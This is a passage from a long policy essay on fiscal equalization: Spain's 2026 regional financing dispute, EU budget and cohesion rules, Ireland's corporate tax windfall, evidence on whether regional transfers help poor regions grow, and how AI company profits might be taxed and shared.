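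Spain can let the Basque Country and Navarre collect their own taxes and pay only for common services because both regions are small. Madrid and Catalonia together produce almost 40% of Spain's output. If they had the same arrangement, poorer regions would lose most of the money that now reaches them from richer ones.

### Catalonia and the reform of 2026

Catalonia belongs to the common system, in which regions pool most of the standard yield of their taxes. Catalan governments have long wanted to collect all taxes themselves, as the Basques do, and pay the central government for services and for support to poorer regions. They complain that Catalonia ranks near the top in what it can raise but much lower after transfers. They want a guarantee that equalization will not change the ranking of regions, similar to the limit in Germany's constitution.

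Regions that oppose a separate deal for Catalonia say that people and companies pay taxes, not territories, and that bargaining privately with one rich region treats citizens unequally. They also doubt that a Catalan government with its own tax office would keep sharing as much, and the Basque case gives them some reason to. But the present formula is hard to defend as simply helping the poor, because Valencia is poorer than average and has long received less per resident than many other regions.

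The dispute has had consequences well beyond budgets. In 2012 Spain's prime minister refused the Catalan government's request for a fiscal pact, and support for independence rose during those years of austerity. In 2017 the Catalan government held an independence referendum even though the Constitutional Court had suspended it. Catalans had many other grievances, but the refusal strengthened those who said Catalonia could not get a fair deal within Spain.

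In 2024 the Socialists promised Catalonia a special funding arrangement in return for the support of a pro-independence party. *El nou finançament s'aprova avui malgrat el "no" de la majoria* (Serra, 2026) reports that the more modest proposal that followed would give Catalonia an extra €4.7 billion but not the power to collect all taxes, which Catalans call "the key to the cash box". The regions together would receive €21 billion more (Barrionuevo, 2026, *El Gobierno saca adelante su propuesta de financiación autonómica*). Catalonia, which has about a sixth of Spain's population and a fifth of its economy, would get 22% of that.

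Almost every other region in the common system still rejected the proposal, which passed the council of finance ministers on September 4 with the votes of the central government, Catalonia and the Canary Islands (Font 2026, *El nou finançament supera el tràmit del Consell de Política Fiscal*). Madrid, the largest donor, stayed away. Castilla-La Mancha and Asturias voted no even though the prime minister's party governs them (Ibáñez 2026, *Sánchez impone su financiación para Cataluña frente a las CCAA*).

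These regions were turning down more money. Some of this is party politics, but the Socialist-run regions' votes suggest that governments also compare what they get with what others get. The OECD working paper likewise finds that support depends on whether taxpayers in donor regions think they pay a fair share and that recipients use the money well.

The reform's supporters then needed a majority in Congress. A dozen regions thought the offer too generous to Catalonia, which itself wanted more. El Español's *Las CCAA del PP llevarán la nueva financiación autonómica al Constitucional* (2026) reported that regions run by the conservative People's Party planned to challenge the law in the Constitutional Court if it passed. Junts, a Catalan party whose votes the government needed, wanted a separate arrangement for Catalonia (El Plural's *La financiación autonómica llega al Congreso con Junts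 como árbitro*, 2026). In mid-September the treasury was asking the People's Party for support, and Junts had not yet settled its position (El Plural's *Hacienda pide al PP apoyo en el Congreso*, 2026).

### Commissions, review dates and partial equalization

Australia created the Commonwealth Grants Commission in 1933, the same year two-thirds of Western Australian voters backed secession. The state was poor at the time and blamed national tariffs for raising its farmers' costs. Britain's parliament declined to act on the vote. Western Australia received special grants on the commission's advice for decades, but it later became a donor and resented the system more than any other donor state.

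An independent commission takes many disputes out of politics. In Australia, state officials can argue with the commission's staff about the cost of remote schools, and the commission must publish its reasons. In Canada, the federal government both writes the formula and funds the payments, so provinces suspect that it chooses the rules to save money or win votes. But even an independent commission only advises on how to reach a goal that politicians set, so Australia's could not stop parliament from changing that goal in 2018.

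India's constitution requires the president to appoint a new finance commission at least every five years to recommend how to share central taxes. Richer southern states still complain that the formula favors the populous north, but they know when they can next argue for changing it.

Review dates help only if missing one has consequences. Germany's 2001 law was due to expire at the end of 2019, and federal and state leaders agreed on the outline of a replacement three years before the deadline. Spain's leaders promised in 2017 to reform a system dating from 2009, but the old rules stayed in force, so anyone who preferred them could wait. Canada must renew its program every five years, and recent renewals have changed little. But an expiry date puts recipients at risk, since they have more to lose if talks fail. German recipients have some protection because the constitution would still require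 equalization.

Partial equalization usually leaves donors better off than recipients and lets them keep some of their growth. It has not satisfied Bavaria, even though the state remains at the top after equalization by the formula's measure. It may have reduced opposition from other donors, since neither Baden-Württemberg nor Hesse joined Bavaria's lawsuit, although both had sued in the past. Cutting the equalization rate could reduce opposition further, but a system that lasts because it redistributes very little has not achieved much.

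### Where systems last

The most consistent difference between rich regions that keep paying and those that don't is who collects the taxes. Bavaria, Alberta and Catalonia have all objected through protests, lawsuits or votes, but their taxpayers still contribute because the central government or a national law controls the main taxes. The Basque Country collects its own taxes and contributes little to poorer regions, and national feeling in Spain has not been enough to change that.

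A central treasury that can compensate regions that lose money is almost as common. Germany's federal government compensated them when the eastern states joined and again in the 2020 reform, Australia's did in 2018, and Spain's has offered to. This keeps donors in the system, but taxpayers in the same rich regions provide much of the money through federal taxes. Donors also usually remain richer than recipients after equalization, and they usually have a court or a scheduled negotiation where they can object.

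These federations are too few to show how much each condition matters, and they all also make leaving difficult. A country that hosts AI companies would start closer to the Basque position, because it would collect the tax itself and no higher treasury could deduct its contribution or compensate it for paying.

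## How much does the European Union redistribute without being a state?

The European Union (EU) has moved money from richer to poorer member countries for about fifty years, although it cannot levy a tax without every member's consent and any member may leave. No other group of sovereign countries has kept up transfers of this size for so long. The transfers are still small compared with those in a federation. The whole EU budget is less than 2% of public spending in the Union, according to the Robert Schuman Foundation's *Cadre financier pluriannuel 2028-2034* (2026), and only part of it goes to poorer places. Equalization alone averaged 3.6% of government spending in the sixteen countries the OECD compared.

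### How members pay

The EU calls its sources of revenue "own resources", though national governments collect nearly all of the money and pass it on.

| Source | What each member pays |
|---|---|
| Customs duties | 75% of the duties it collects on imports from outside the EU |
| VAT | 0.3% of a standardized VAT base, with a limit for countries where that base is large relative to income |
| Plastics | €0.80 per kilogram of plastic packaging waste that it does not recycle, with a discount for poorer members |
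| National income | The same percentage of gross national income (GNI) for every member, set each year to cover the rest of the budget |

By far the largest payment members make to the EU is based on GNI, the total income of a country's residents and companies. Every member pays the same percentage, so the payment doesn't change relative income differences between countries. The redistribution comes almost entirely from how the EU spends the money.

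Customs duties are the nearest thing the EU has to a shared windfall. Many goods bound for Germany or Austria enter through Rotterdam, so the Netherlands collects far more duty than Dutch consumers pay. Members agreed long ago that this revenue belongs to all of them, and the Netherlands keeps only a quarter of it, officially to cover the cost of collection, though even that is generous. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU countries discuss ‘realistic acceptable volume’ for Europe-wide taxes*, reports widespread support among governments for cutting the share to 10%.

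### How the EU allocates cohesion money

About a third of the current budget goes to cohesion policy, which pays for roads, railways, research centers and job training, mostly in poorer regions. Farm support takes another large share, but it depends more on farmland than on poverty.

A region counts as less developed if its GDP per resident, adjusted for local prices, is below 75% of the EU average. Under the rules for 2021 to 2027, such a region's allocation starts from the gap between its GDP per resident and the average, multiplied by its population. The EU pays a percentage of that amount, set higher for poorer countries, and adds money for problems such as unemployment. It then caps each country's total relative to the size of its economy, so the poorest members can receive less than they would without the cap.

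For 2028 to 2034, governments are negotiating over a simpler key that would also cover farm money. In the version in the Council of the EU's *Multiannual Financial Framework (MFF) 2028-2034* (2026), a draft from June, each country's share depends on:

(*p* + *q*) ÷ 2 × (1 ÷ *y*)²

Here *p* is the country's share of the EU's population, *q* is its share of the EU's rural residents at risk of poverty, and *y* is its GNI per resident relative to the EU average. If two countries each have 2% of the population and 3% of the rural poor, the one with 80% of the average income scores 2.5% × 1.56, or 3.9%, and the one with 125% scores 1.6%. The draft then adjusts for very poor regions and low farm payments, and scales the results to add up to 100%.

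A further rule undoes much of this, because no country's share may fall below 80% or rise above 105% of its share in 2021 to 2027. A country that had 4% of the funds in that period will get between 3.2% and 4.2% of the new funds, however much its income has changed. The draft also sets aside €5.2 billion for poorer members that would otherwise lose too much. The allocation key therefore reflects earlier bargains at least as much as need.

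Cohesion money also comes with conditions that equalization does not have. The EU would pay at most 85% of a project's cost in less developed regions, 60% in regions between 75% and 100% of the average, and 40% in richer ones, so the recipient would have to fund the rest. Governments must meet agreed targets before the EU pays them, and they must respect the rule of law. The EU has withheld billions of euros from Hungary over its courts and corruption, much as Söder's party would like to do with German states whose governments it considers extremist.

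### The size of net payments

A member's net balance is what it receives from the EU budget minus what it pays. In recent years the large net contributors, such as Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, have had negative balances of roughly 0.2% to 0.5% of national income. The countries that gain most, mainly in central and eastern Europe and the Baltic, have had positive balances of 1% to 3% of national income.

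Germany's net payment to the EU has recently been between about €13 billion and €20 billion a year, or around €200 per resident. Bavaria gave up almost €900 per resident to other German states in 2025. A Bavarian therefore contributes over four times as much to states such as Bremen, Berlin and Thuringia as to poorer EU countries, although income gaps are far larger within the EU than within Germany.

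The difference looks smaller as a share of recipients' GDP, because many recipients have small economies. Thuringia gained nearly 3% of its GDP from other states, not much more than the EU's biggest gainers receive, though those countries start much further behind.

Suppose average income in the EU is €40,000 per resident and a poorer member has €26,000. If every government could raise 40% of income in tax, the average fiscal capacity would be €16,000 and the poorer member's would be €10,400, a gap of €5,600. A net transfer of 2% of the poorer member's income, or €520 per resident, would close about 9% of that gap, compared with 63% in the first stage of the German system. The comparison is rough because EU money goes to projects and farmers as well as to treasuries, but no reasonable adjustment would bring the two percentages close.

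A net contributor's balance with the EU budget leaves out what its companies earn by selling across the EU, and the contracts they win to build the roads and railways that cohesion money pays for. Net contributors often quote the balance as if it were the full price of membership.

### Why the contributors keep paying

Rich members have mostly agreed to larger transfers when they wanted something from poorer ones. The EU's predecessor set up a regional fund in 1975, two years after Britain and Ireland joined. In 1988, as leaders prepared to remove the remaining barriers to trade, they doubled regional spending because the poorer members feared their industries would not survive the competition. A fund for Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland followed in the 1990s, alongside the plan for a single currency. The ten countries that joined in 2004, most of them formerly communist, could expect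 cohesion money, but they also had to open their markets and adopt thousands of pages of EU law.

Non-members pay for access to the market too. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein trade in most goods and services on the EU's terms without belonging to it, and they have agreed to give poorer EU members about €3.3 billion for 2021 to 2028. Norway provides nearly all of this, at a modest cost of around 0.1% of its GDP a year. Norway has no vote in the EU, and its people feel little common nationality with Romanians, so it most likely pays for the sake of trade.

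Treaty law makes these bargains binding. The EU's treaties commit it to reducing disparities between regions, though they set no amount. A government that underpays its contribution owes interest, and the Commission, the EU's executive, can take it to the Court of Justice. The rules on national contributions remain in force until every member agrees to replace them, so a net contributor cannot stop paying by refusing to agree to new ones.

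Unlike Bavaria in Germany, a net contributor to the EU can leave. Britain did so in 2020, after a campaign that emphasized its payments to Brussels. It also gave up its place in the single market, and no other net contributor has followed. Its departure removed one of the largest payers, and the remaining members divided the shortfall among themselves.

The EU's seven-year budget framework needs unanimity among governments and the consent of the European Parliament, as The Brussels Times notes in *EU Parliament clashes with Council over budget cuts in long-term plan* (2026). Between negotiations, members know roughly what they will pay. Unanimity protects donors much better than the Bundesrat protects Bavaria, but it also gives recipients a veto. That helps explain why cohesion money reaches even rich regions and why the new allocation key has a floor for every country.

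Rebates are the most direct concession to rich members. Britain won the first lasting one in 1984 because it had few farmers and received little farm support. It was refunded about two-thirds of its net contribution. Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, Austria and Denmark now get fixed reductions together worth €7.6 billion a year at 2020 prices. All members finance these in proportion to national income, so France, which has no rebate, pays more than €1 billion a year towards the rebates of countries that are mostly richer per head.

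The Commission wants to end rebates from 2028. Leaders left the question open at their summit a year ago, according to Agence Europe's *Rebates put on hold in negotiations for MFF 2028-2034* (2025). The Netherlands insists on keeping its rebate, and the Robert Schuman Foundation expects that France, whose net contribution is likely to rise, may ask for one of its own.

### Borrowing together in 2020

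The EU normally has to balance its budget each year. In 2020, with the pandemic pushing Italy and Spain into deep recessions, leaders made an exception and let the Commission borrow €750 billion on financial markets for a recovery program, NextGenerationEU. The Commission could distribute €390 billion as grants and lend the other €360 billion to member governments.

The grants redistributed more than ordinary EU spending does. The EU allocated them by population, income, unemployment and the depth of the recession. Members repay them through the common budget, largely in proportion to national income. A country that received 4% of the grants and earns 2% of the EU's income would get €15.6 billion and eventually repay about €7.8 billion, plus interest. Each country that took a loan must repay it itself.

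Austria, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden objected, and got the proposed €500 billion in grants reduced and their own rebates increased or continued. To reassure lenders, all members raised the maximum the EU can require them to contribute by 0.6% of GNI. The increase lasts until the debt is repaid, or until the end of 2058 at the latest.

The members spent the borrowed money before agreeing who would repay it, and six years later they are still arguing about it. Leaders hoped that new EU revenue would repay the debt, but the plastics payment is the only new source introduced since. Without others, repayment must come from national contributions or cuts to other spending. The June draft reserves €149 billion for principal and interest from 2028 to 2034, at 2025 prices, equal to more than three-quarters of the €195 billion it guarantees to less developed regions.

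### The budget for 2028 to 2034

The European Commission opened the negotiations in July 2025 with a proposal for €1,984 billion over seven years, or 1.26% of the EU's GNI, including 0.11% to repay the debt. The European Parliament wants €2.01 trillion plus debt repayment, according to eucrim's *Deliberations on the New EU Long-Term Budget*. In June 2026, Cyprus, which then chaired the governments' talks, proposed cutting the Commission's figure by only 2%, to €1,947 billion (Eunews, 2026). Agence Europe's *MFF 2028-2034* (2026) judged that draft clearly favorable to the countries that defend cohesion spending. Agence Europe also reported that Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, demanded a "significantly less costly" draft.

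The Commission also wants to merge cohesion, farm, fisheries and migration money into a single plan for each country, and to pay governments when they reach agreed targets, as the recovery program does. This would let governments move money to where they need it, but regions and farmers fear competing for the same money, with national ministers deciding between them. In response, the June draft sets minimum amounts for less developed regions and for farmers' incomes.

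On November 21 António Costa, who chairs EU leaders' summits, proposed a budget of about €1.78 trillion. Parliament's negotiators put this at 0.97% of gross national income, excluding debt repayment, compared with the 1.11% that leaders agreed in 2020. Euronews' *EU budget* (2026) reports that Costa's plan would cut cohesion funding for the first time and slow debt repayment.

A special summit on the plan ended without a deal on November 27. *Special EU summit lays bare divisions over long-term budget, Ukraine funding* (Zhu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes two camps. Seven "frugal" countries, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, want a smaller budget. Seventeen "Friends of Cohesion", including Italy, Poland, Romania and Spain, want to protect regional and farm money. France objects to cuts in spending on competitiveness. Germany will support the budget only if all 27 members share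 the cost of a new loan to Ukraine, which has little to do with regional policy. Members can attach such unrelated demands because each has a veto over the budget.

Leaders meet again on December 17 and 18. If they don't reach a deal then, Emmanuel Macron, the French president, says he will not conclude the talks so close to the election in April and May, which would leave the talks to his successor. Marine Le Pen, a far-right candidate, has promised to halve France's net contribution. Without a deal, the old spending limits would continue, but most programs also need new laws before they can pay out money in January 2028.

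### A levy on large companies, or on digital services

The Commission's plan for new revenue included a yearly charge on companies with sales above €100 million. The charge would rise in steps from €100,000 to a maximum of €750,000, so a technology company with sales of €100 billion would pay the same as a supermarket chain with sales of €1 billion. Companies that made a loss would also pay. Both features make the charge a poor way to collect economic rent. Bertuzzi reports that most governments criticized it, mainly because they are trying to make it easier to do business.

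Costa's plan replaces the charge with a 3% levy on digital services. The levy is one of five new revenue sources, which together appear intended to raise at least €60 billion a year, according to one of Parliament's negotiators. It would supply only a small part of that, since the Commission has estimated that taxes on digital services, online gambling and cryptocurrency could together raise up to €11 billion.

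France supports the digital levy, according to The Irish Times' *EU digital levy would be bad for Ireland* (2026). Luxembourg's prime minister warns that the United States would retaliate if the levy hit American technology companies. Ireland, which currently chairs the budget talks among governments, has promised to oppose the levy. Its Europe minister, Thomas Byrne, argues in Euronews' *EU budget talks* (2026) that a tax that makes it harder for companies to compete and employ people is self-defeating. Ireland also has more to lose than most countries because many of the companies that would pay the levy have their European headquarters there and pay Irish tax on their profits.

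### Ireland and the profits of technology companies

Ireland was among the main beneficiaries of EU transfers in the early 1990s, when its net receipts were around 5% of national income. How much that money contributed to its later growth is disputed. Ireland has usually been a net contributor since the mid-2010s, when its corporate tax revenue began rising sharply.

Ireland's corporation tax revenue rose from €4.6 billion in 2014 to about €28 billion in 2024, excluding Apple's back taxes. Ten companies pay more than half of it. Most are American technology and drug companies, and much of their profit comes from patents, software and other intellectual property that they hold in Ireland.

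A company can use a contract to move profit to Ireland while its engineers stay in California and its factory stays in China. An Irish subsidiary buys the rights to a product from another part of the group, then records sales of that product in many countries as its own. It deducts the cost of the rights from its taxable profit over several years and pays Irish tax on the rest, traditionally at 12.5%, though the largest companies have faced a minimum of 15% since 2024.

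Ireland's measured GDP grew by about a quarter in 2015, mainly because a few multinationals, above all Apple, had moved intellectual property there. Wages and employment grew much more slowly. Irish statisticians have since published a modified version of GNI that removes most of the distortion.

The EU budget uses ordinary GNI, which in principle excludes the profits of foreign owners. But it counts income before depreciation, the yearly loss in value of machines, buildings and rights. Ireland's GNI therefore includes depreciation on intellectual property that belongs to foreign groups, and Ireland pays contributions on income that no Irish resident receives. Largely because of this depreciation, ordinary GNI has recently been around €100 billion a year higher than modified GNI.

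Even so, very little of the gain reaches other members. The contribution based on national income is roughly 0.6% of GNI, so Ireland owes about €740 million more a year on €100 billion of inflated income and some €23 billion of extra tax revenue. That is about 3 cents for each euro of additional corporate tax, whereas Bavaria gives up 53 cents of an extra euro of state tax under the German formula.

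Ireland could also lose some cohesion money. If its measured income is a third too high, its score under the proposed key falls by almost half because the key squares the ratio, although the 80% floor would limit the loss. Ireland's allocation is too small for this to change the overall result much.

Ireland's defenders rightly point out that the multinationals also have real factories, offices and tens of thousands of well-paid employees there, and that other members could have cut their own tax rates. But a subsidiary in Dublin can earn profits from customers in France or Poland, and each of those countries receives at most a very small share of the resulting tax through the EU budget.

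Ireland has the same problem as Mainz on a national scale, because a handful of companies could take much of the revenue elsewhere. It has begun putting part of the money into two public funds, one for pensions and other costs of an aging population and one for infrastructure and climate projects. Mainz had no comparable plan when BioNTech's taxes arrived. Most of Ireland's windfall still goes into the ordinary budget, and the EU has no common treasury that would compensate Ireland if the windfall disappeared.

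### What the Apple judgment changed

In 2016 the Commission ordered Ireland to collect €13 billion from Apple. In 1991 and 2007, Irish tax authorities had let two Apple subsidiaries assign most of their profits to head offices that had no staff or premises and were not taxable in any country. The Commission considered this state aid, meaning a selective advantage that distorts competition within the EU. Apple and the Irish government appealed. A lower court sided with them in 2020, but the Court of Justice ruled for the Commission in September 2024, and its decision is final.

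Almost all of Apple's back taxes, about €14 billion with interest, went to Ireland, which had argued for eight years that Apple did not owe them. The Commission had said that other countries could claim a share if they showed that Apple should have recorded some of its profits in those countries, but they obtained very little. Even if statisticians count the full sum as Irish income, it adds only about €80 million to what Ireland pays the EU.

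State-aid law exists to protect competition, so it makes the government that granted a company an advantage recover it from the company. It can stop a country from making a special deal with one company but not from setting a low tax rate for every company, and it gives other members no share of the revenue.

OpenAI and Anthropic already serve European customers through Irish subsidiaries. If one of them earned another €10 billion of profit in Ireland and paid 15% tax on it, Ireland would collect €1.5 billion. Assuming the rest of the profit belonged to foreign owners and no intellectual property moved, Ireland's GNI would rise only by the amount of the tax, and its payment to the EU would increase by about €9 million.

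## Do equalization transfers help poor regions catch up?

Canada's federal government has paid equalization to the same five provinces every year since 1957, and all five still have below-average incomes. The payments are meant to finance services comparable to those elsewhere in Canada, not to make the provinces richer. A province can run good hospitals for decades without its economy catching up, so the persistent income gap doesn't mean the program has failed.

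Transfers that fund services now need a different design from transfers meant to raise incomes later. Service funding usually comes every year, without conditions, for as long as the gap lasts. Transfers for growth go to investments, and ideally a region stops needing the money.

The equalization systems of Canada, Germany, Australia and Japan are meant to help pay for public services, as is Switzerland's guaranteed minimum, while the EU's cohesion policy aims at growth. Germany has pursued both aims to some extent. Until 2019, its federal government also gave the eastern states special grants to make up for decades of neglected infrastructure.

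Boadway (2003), in *The Theory and Practice of Equalization*, describes equalization as fairness between people who are equally well off but live in different regions, not as a way to narrow income gaps. The services it pays for can still raise incomes later, since a child who goes to a better school may earn more as an adult.

### Comparing countries

The OECD found no significant relationship across countries between the strength of equalization and differences in regional income per person. It measured strength by how much each system reduces differences in revenue per resident between governments, and compared this with regional income differences in roughly the same year, between 2016 and 2018. If the two were unrelated, chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong about 35% of the time (P = 0.35). The OECD also lists Canada, Germany and Lithuania as countries that combine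 strong equalization with a high degree of regional convergence.

This comparison cannot show whether equalization helps regions catch up or holds them back. It covers income gaps at one point in time, not how they changed. Countries with large gaps may also adopt stronger equalization because of those gaps, which would make an effective system look useless. And the measure counts Australia's very large system as negative equalization, because the system widens differences in revenue.

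### Just above and just below the EU's threshold

EU cohesion policy allows a better test, because regions with GDP per resident just below 75% of the EU average qualify for much more money than regions just above it. Regions at 74% and 76% are likely to be similar in other ways, so if those at 74% grow faster, the money is the most plausible cause. Economists call this a regression-discontinuity design.

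In *Going NUTS*, Becker, Egger and von Ehrlich (2009) used this design to study Objective 1, the program that distributed about 70% of the EU's structural funds, over three budget periods from 1989 to 2006. Recipient regions received an average of 1.1% to 1.8% of their GDP, depending on the period. The EU followed the threshold in 628 of the 674 cases, and the method allows for the exceptions.

The program raised annual growth in GDP per resident by about 1.6 percentage points. Over seven years, that would have lifted a region from 74% of the EU average to about 83%, assuming it would otherwise have kept pace with the average. By a rough calculation, each euro spent added €1.20 to GDP. But the program did not make employment grow faster.

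Earlier research had reached conflicting conclusions, partly because it compared very different regions. In 1999, GDP per resident in the average recipient region was 53% of that in the average non-recipient region. Poor regions may grow faster or slower than rich ones for many reasons, so comparing the two groups directly cannot isolate the effect of the funds.

The estimate is most reliable for regions near the threshold and may not apply to the poorest ones. It could also be too high if companies moved from regions just above the line to collect grants just below it, although Becker and colleagues checked for effects across regional borders. Cohesion money pays for approved investments, so the result may not hold for unconditional equalization money.

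### Education, institutions and the amount of money

The average effect hides large differences between regions. *Absorptive Capacity and the Growth Effects of Regional Transfers* estimates how the effect varies with the education of a region's workforce and the quality of its government. Transfers led to faster income growth in only about 30% of the regions and to more investment in only 21%. These regions had enough educated workers and good enough institutions to use the money well.

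A single fund can't easily both help the neediest regions and promote growth. A region with weak schools and a poorly run government may need money most, yet its economy is likely to gain least from an investment grant.

Larger grants do not necessarily produce more growth. *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, also by Becker, Egger and von Ehrlich, estimates that 36% of recipient regions got more than the amount that would have maximized growth across the EU. For 18% of recipient regions, a cut would not have slowed their growth.

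Newer results also suggest that the gains may not last. Economists who extended the comparison to 2013 found a weaker effect during the financial crisis, particularly in the countries hit hardest. Regions that lost Objective 1 status tended to lose their earlier gains. Some of the earlier growth may therefore have come from the spending itself, which keeps builders and suppliers busy only while it continues.

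### Tax offices and tax rates

Equalization could also hold a region back if its government neglects its tax base. Bremen keeps only about 8 cents of each extra euro of state tax revenue, so it has little fiscal reason to attract companies or check their tax returns.

Germany's states run the tax offices. Suppose one more auditor costs a state €70,000 a year and brings in €300,000 of state tax revenue. After equalization, Bavaria would keep about €140,000 of that and gain from hiring the auditor. Bremen would keep about €25,000 and lose money, although German governments as a whole would gain. *Fiscal Equalization and Tax Enforcement* (Bönke, Schröder and Jochimsen 2019) uses data on states and individual taxpayers and finds evidence that states that keep more of each additional euro exploit their tax base more fully. The data predate Germany's current formula, but the incentive remains.

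By contrast, equalization encourages states to raise tax rates. A higher rate usually shrinks a state's tax base, and a formula that uses average rates treats the smaller base as lower fiscal capacity. The other governments then compensate the state for part of the loss its tax increase caused.

Suppose a small German state has €10 billion of property sales a year and raises its tax on them from 5% to 6%. Some people decide not to move, and sales fall to €9.6 billion. The €400 million of lost sales would have brought in €24 million at the new rate. But the state's measured capacity falls by about €21 million, because the formula applies the average rate of 5.3% to the lost sales. At an equalization rate of 63%, the state gets about €13 million back. Bremen, with its federal grant, would recover about €19 million.

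German states have been able to set this tax since 2007. Over the following decade they raised it 26 times and never lowered it, and the average rate rose from 3.5% to 5.3%. Economists estimate that a state facing full equalization sets its rate about 1.3 percentage points higher than it would with none, after allowing for how rich or poor the state is.

Canadian provinces respond similarly. In *The Incentive Effects of Equalization Grants on Tax Policy*, Ferede (2017) found that equalization encourages provinces to raise business and personal income tax rates. He separated this incentive from the effect of having more money by using the formula's break between recipient and other provinces.

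Regions competing for companies may set taxes too low, and equalization counteracts that by encouraging higher rates. But high business taxes make it harder for a poor region to attract employers, and a tax on property purchases makes it more expensive to move for a job.

There is less evidence that governments neglect economic development itself. The Australian inquiry and Rhineland-Palatinate's spending on research in Mainz both suggest that they often don't.

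### Can transfers prevent wasteful migration?

Economists also disagree about whether equalization encourages people to live where they are most productive. *Efficiency and Equalization Payments in a Federal System of Government* (Boadway and Flatters, 1982) sets out the standard argument that it can.

Suppose a worker would produce and earn $60,000 a year in New Brunswick and $57,000 in Alberta. Alberta uses its oil royalties to give each resident lower taxes and better services, worth $5,000 more than New Brunswick can offer. The worker moves to Alberta and is $2,000 better off. But the country produces $3,000 less, and the worker's $5,000 comes at the expense of people who already lived in Alberta. If the two provinces shared the royalties equally per resident, the worker would have no reason to move.

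Boadway derives the transfer that prevents this. In a simple case, there are two regions, workers are identical and can move freely, and each additional resident adds the same amount to the cost of services. The efficient transfer to region 1 is then:

*N*₁*N*₂ ÷ (*N*₁ + *N*₂) × (*r*₂ − *r*₁)

Here *N* is a region's population and *r* is its resource revenue per resident. If region 1 has 3 million people and no oil, and region 2 has 1 million people and $6,000 of oil revenue per resident, the transfer from region 2 to region 1 is $4.5 billion, which leaves both with $1,500 per resident. Efficiency in this case requires equalizing resource revenue fully, whereas Canada's formula counts at most half of it before applying a cap.

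Boadway and Flatters extended the argument to taxes on residents, because a province with many high earners can also use better services to attract people. They concluded that equalization should cover revenue from these taxes too.

### Albouy's objection

Albouy (2010), in *Evaluating the Efficiency and Equity of Federal Fiscal Equalization*, agrees that provinces should share oil revenue, because there is no good economic reason to reward people for moving to an oil-rich province. The disagreement is about revenue that depends on what residents earn.

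Using data from the 2001 Canadian census, Albouy found that Ontario and British Columbia paid about 6% more than the national average for workers with the same characteristics, while six provinces paid over 10% less. Workers' skills differed little between provinces, so wages were low mostly because the places themselves were less productive.

Someone who moves from Nova Scotia to Ontario for a better-paid job usually produces more there. But they also pay more federal tax and give up the services that equalization helps finance in Nova Scotia. Albouy estimates that when wages are a dollar higher in one province than in another, federal transfers are 43 cents lower. Including federal taxes and provincial revenue from resources and companies raises the loss to 76 cents, which removes most of the reward for moving to a more productive province.

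In Albouy's simulation, the Atlantic and Prairie provinces have populations 31% above their efficient long-run level, while employment in Ontario is 14% below its efficient level. Alberta is overpopulated mainly because it keeps its oil revenue, and the Atlantic provinces because of federal transfers and taxes. Together, these distortions cost 0.41% of national income a year. Without the transfers, differences in provincial resource and business revenue and in federal taxes would still cost 0.26%, so the transfers add 0.15%, or C$1.6 billion.

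These figures support Boadway and Flatters's argument about oil, since unequal revenue from resources and companies would by itself cost 0.21% of income, more than the transfers add to the cost. They are also evidence against the way Canada distributed its transfers around 2001. The federal government has since made its health and social transfers roughly equal per resident, which should have reduced the problem.

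The cost also depends on how readily people move. Albouy assumes that a lasting gain worth 1% of income eventually raises a province's employment by 3.23%, and acknowledges that such estimates are "somewhat controversial". Many people will never leave their home province and will still need hospitals there.

### What would happen without the transfers?

The economist Bev Dahlby reaches a more favorable conclusion about equalization, though not because of migration. Dahlby's model drops Boadway and Flatters' assumption that each additional worker in a province produces less than the one before, and focuses instead on the harm that taxes do. In the model, if Ottawa ended equalization, recipient provinces would cut services and raise their tax rates by about three to five percentage points. Incomes there would fall, so the federal government would collect less and have to raise its own taxes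 to balance its budget. The loss would be C$310 per person in the provinces that receive no equalization, and between about C$3,700 and C$6,900 per person in those that do.

Losses that large depend on the assumption that provincial tax increases greatly reduce income. If the tax increases reduced income less, donor provinces might gain from ending the payments.

Tombe and Winter (2021), in *Fiscal Integration with Internal Trade*, find that federal transfers reduce Canada's real GDP by 0.8% by shifting jobs to less productive provinces. They estimate that the transfers reduce Alberta's population by over 12% and increase Prince Edward Island's by 50%. But these transfers include pensions, unemployment insurance and differences in federal tax payments. A 2016 version of the paper attributed only about 22% of the money moving between provinces to equalization and other grants to governments.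 Ending equalization alone would therefore affect GDP much less than ending all the transfers. The transfers also raise Prince Edward Island's real income by 30%, which many Canadians may consider worth the lower GDP.

The case for sharing oil revenue is stronger than the case for sharing revenue from high wages, because both sides accept that people should not move just to collect a share of royalties. They disagree about whether a poor province's low revenue from income tax is a problem to correct or a sign that some of its people would be more productive elsewhere.

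### Regions without an AI industry

Money from AI rents could pay for teachers, clinics and income support in regions without AI companies, starting in the first year. The evidence that it would help those regions build an industry of their own is weaker. The most encouraging results come from EU investment grants, which raised output without adding jobs and worked mainly in regions with educated workers and capable governments. Offering AI access and training instead of money might also help less in regions with fewer educated workers, since people need skills to use them.

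The dispute over migration also bears on which AI revenue to share. Property tax on a data center resembles an oil royalty, because a county collects it on what is located there, regardless of what its residents earn. California's income tax revenue from AI employees is harder to classify. Some comes from the sharply rising value of their shares, which may be rent, and some from wages that are high because these employees produce more in California than they would elsewhere. Sharing the tax on rent need not discourage people from moving to where they are more productive, but using the tax on wages to improve services elsewhere could.

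Immigration laws stop most people from moving to countries where AI revenue pays for better services. Preventing wasteful migration is therefore a much weaker reason to share that revenue between countries than within one, and the case for sharing it internationally depends more on fairness.

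## Who can tax the profits of AI companies?

Chipmakers currently earn far more taxable profit from AI than model developers do. Nvidia had net income of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in its latest quarter (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026). OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026).

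A tax on model developers' profits might raise little for years, even if their sales keep growing. Wossnig (2026) reports in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* that the leading developers don't expect consistent profits until about 2029 or 2030, though Anthropic hopes to reach them slightly earlier. Once a company becomes profitable, it can usually deduct its past losses, and US law lets it offset up to 80% of a later year's taxable income this way. If a developer accumulated $60 billion in losses and then earned $20 billion a year, it would owe federal tax on only $4 billion a year for the first three years. Its annual tax bill would be $840 million instead of $4.2 billion.

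Some developers belong to profitable groups. Google, for example, has large advertising profits. If such a group loses money on AI, the loss immediately reduces its tax bill.

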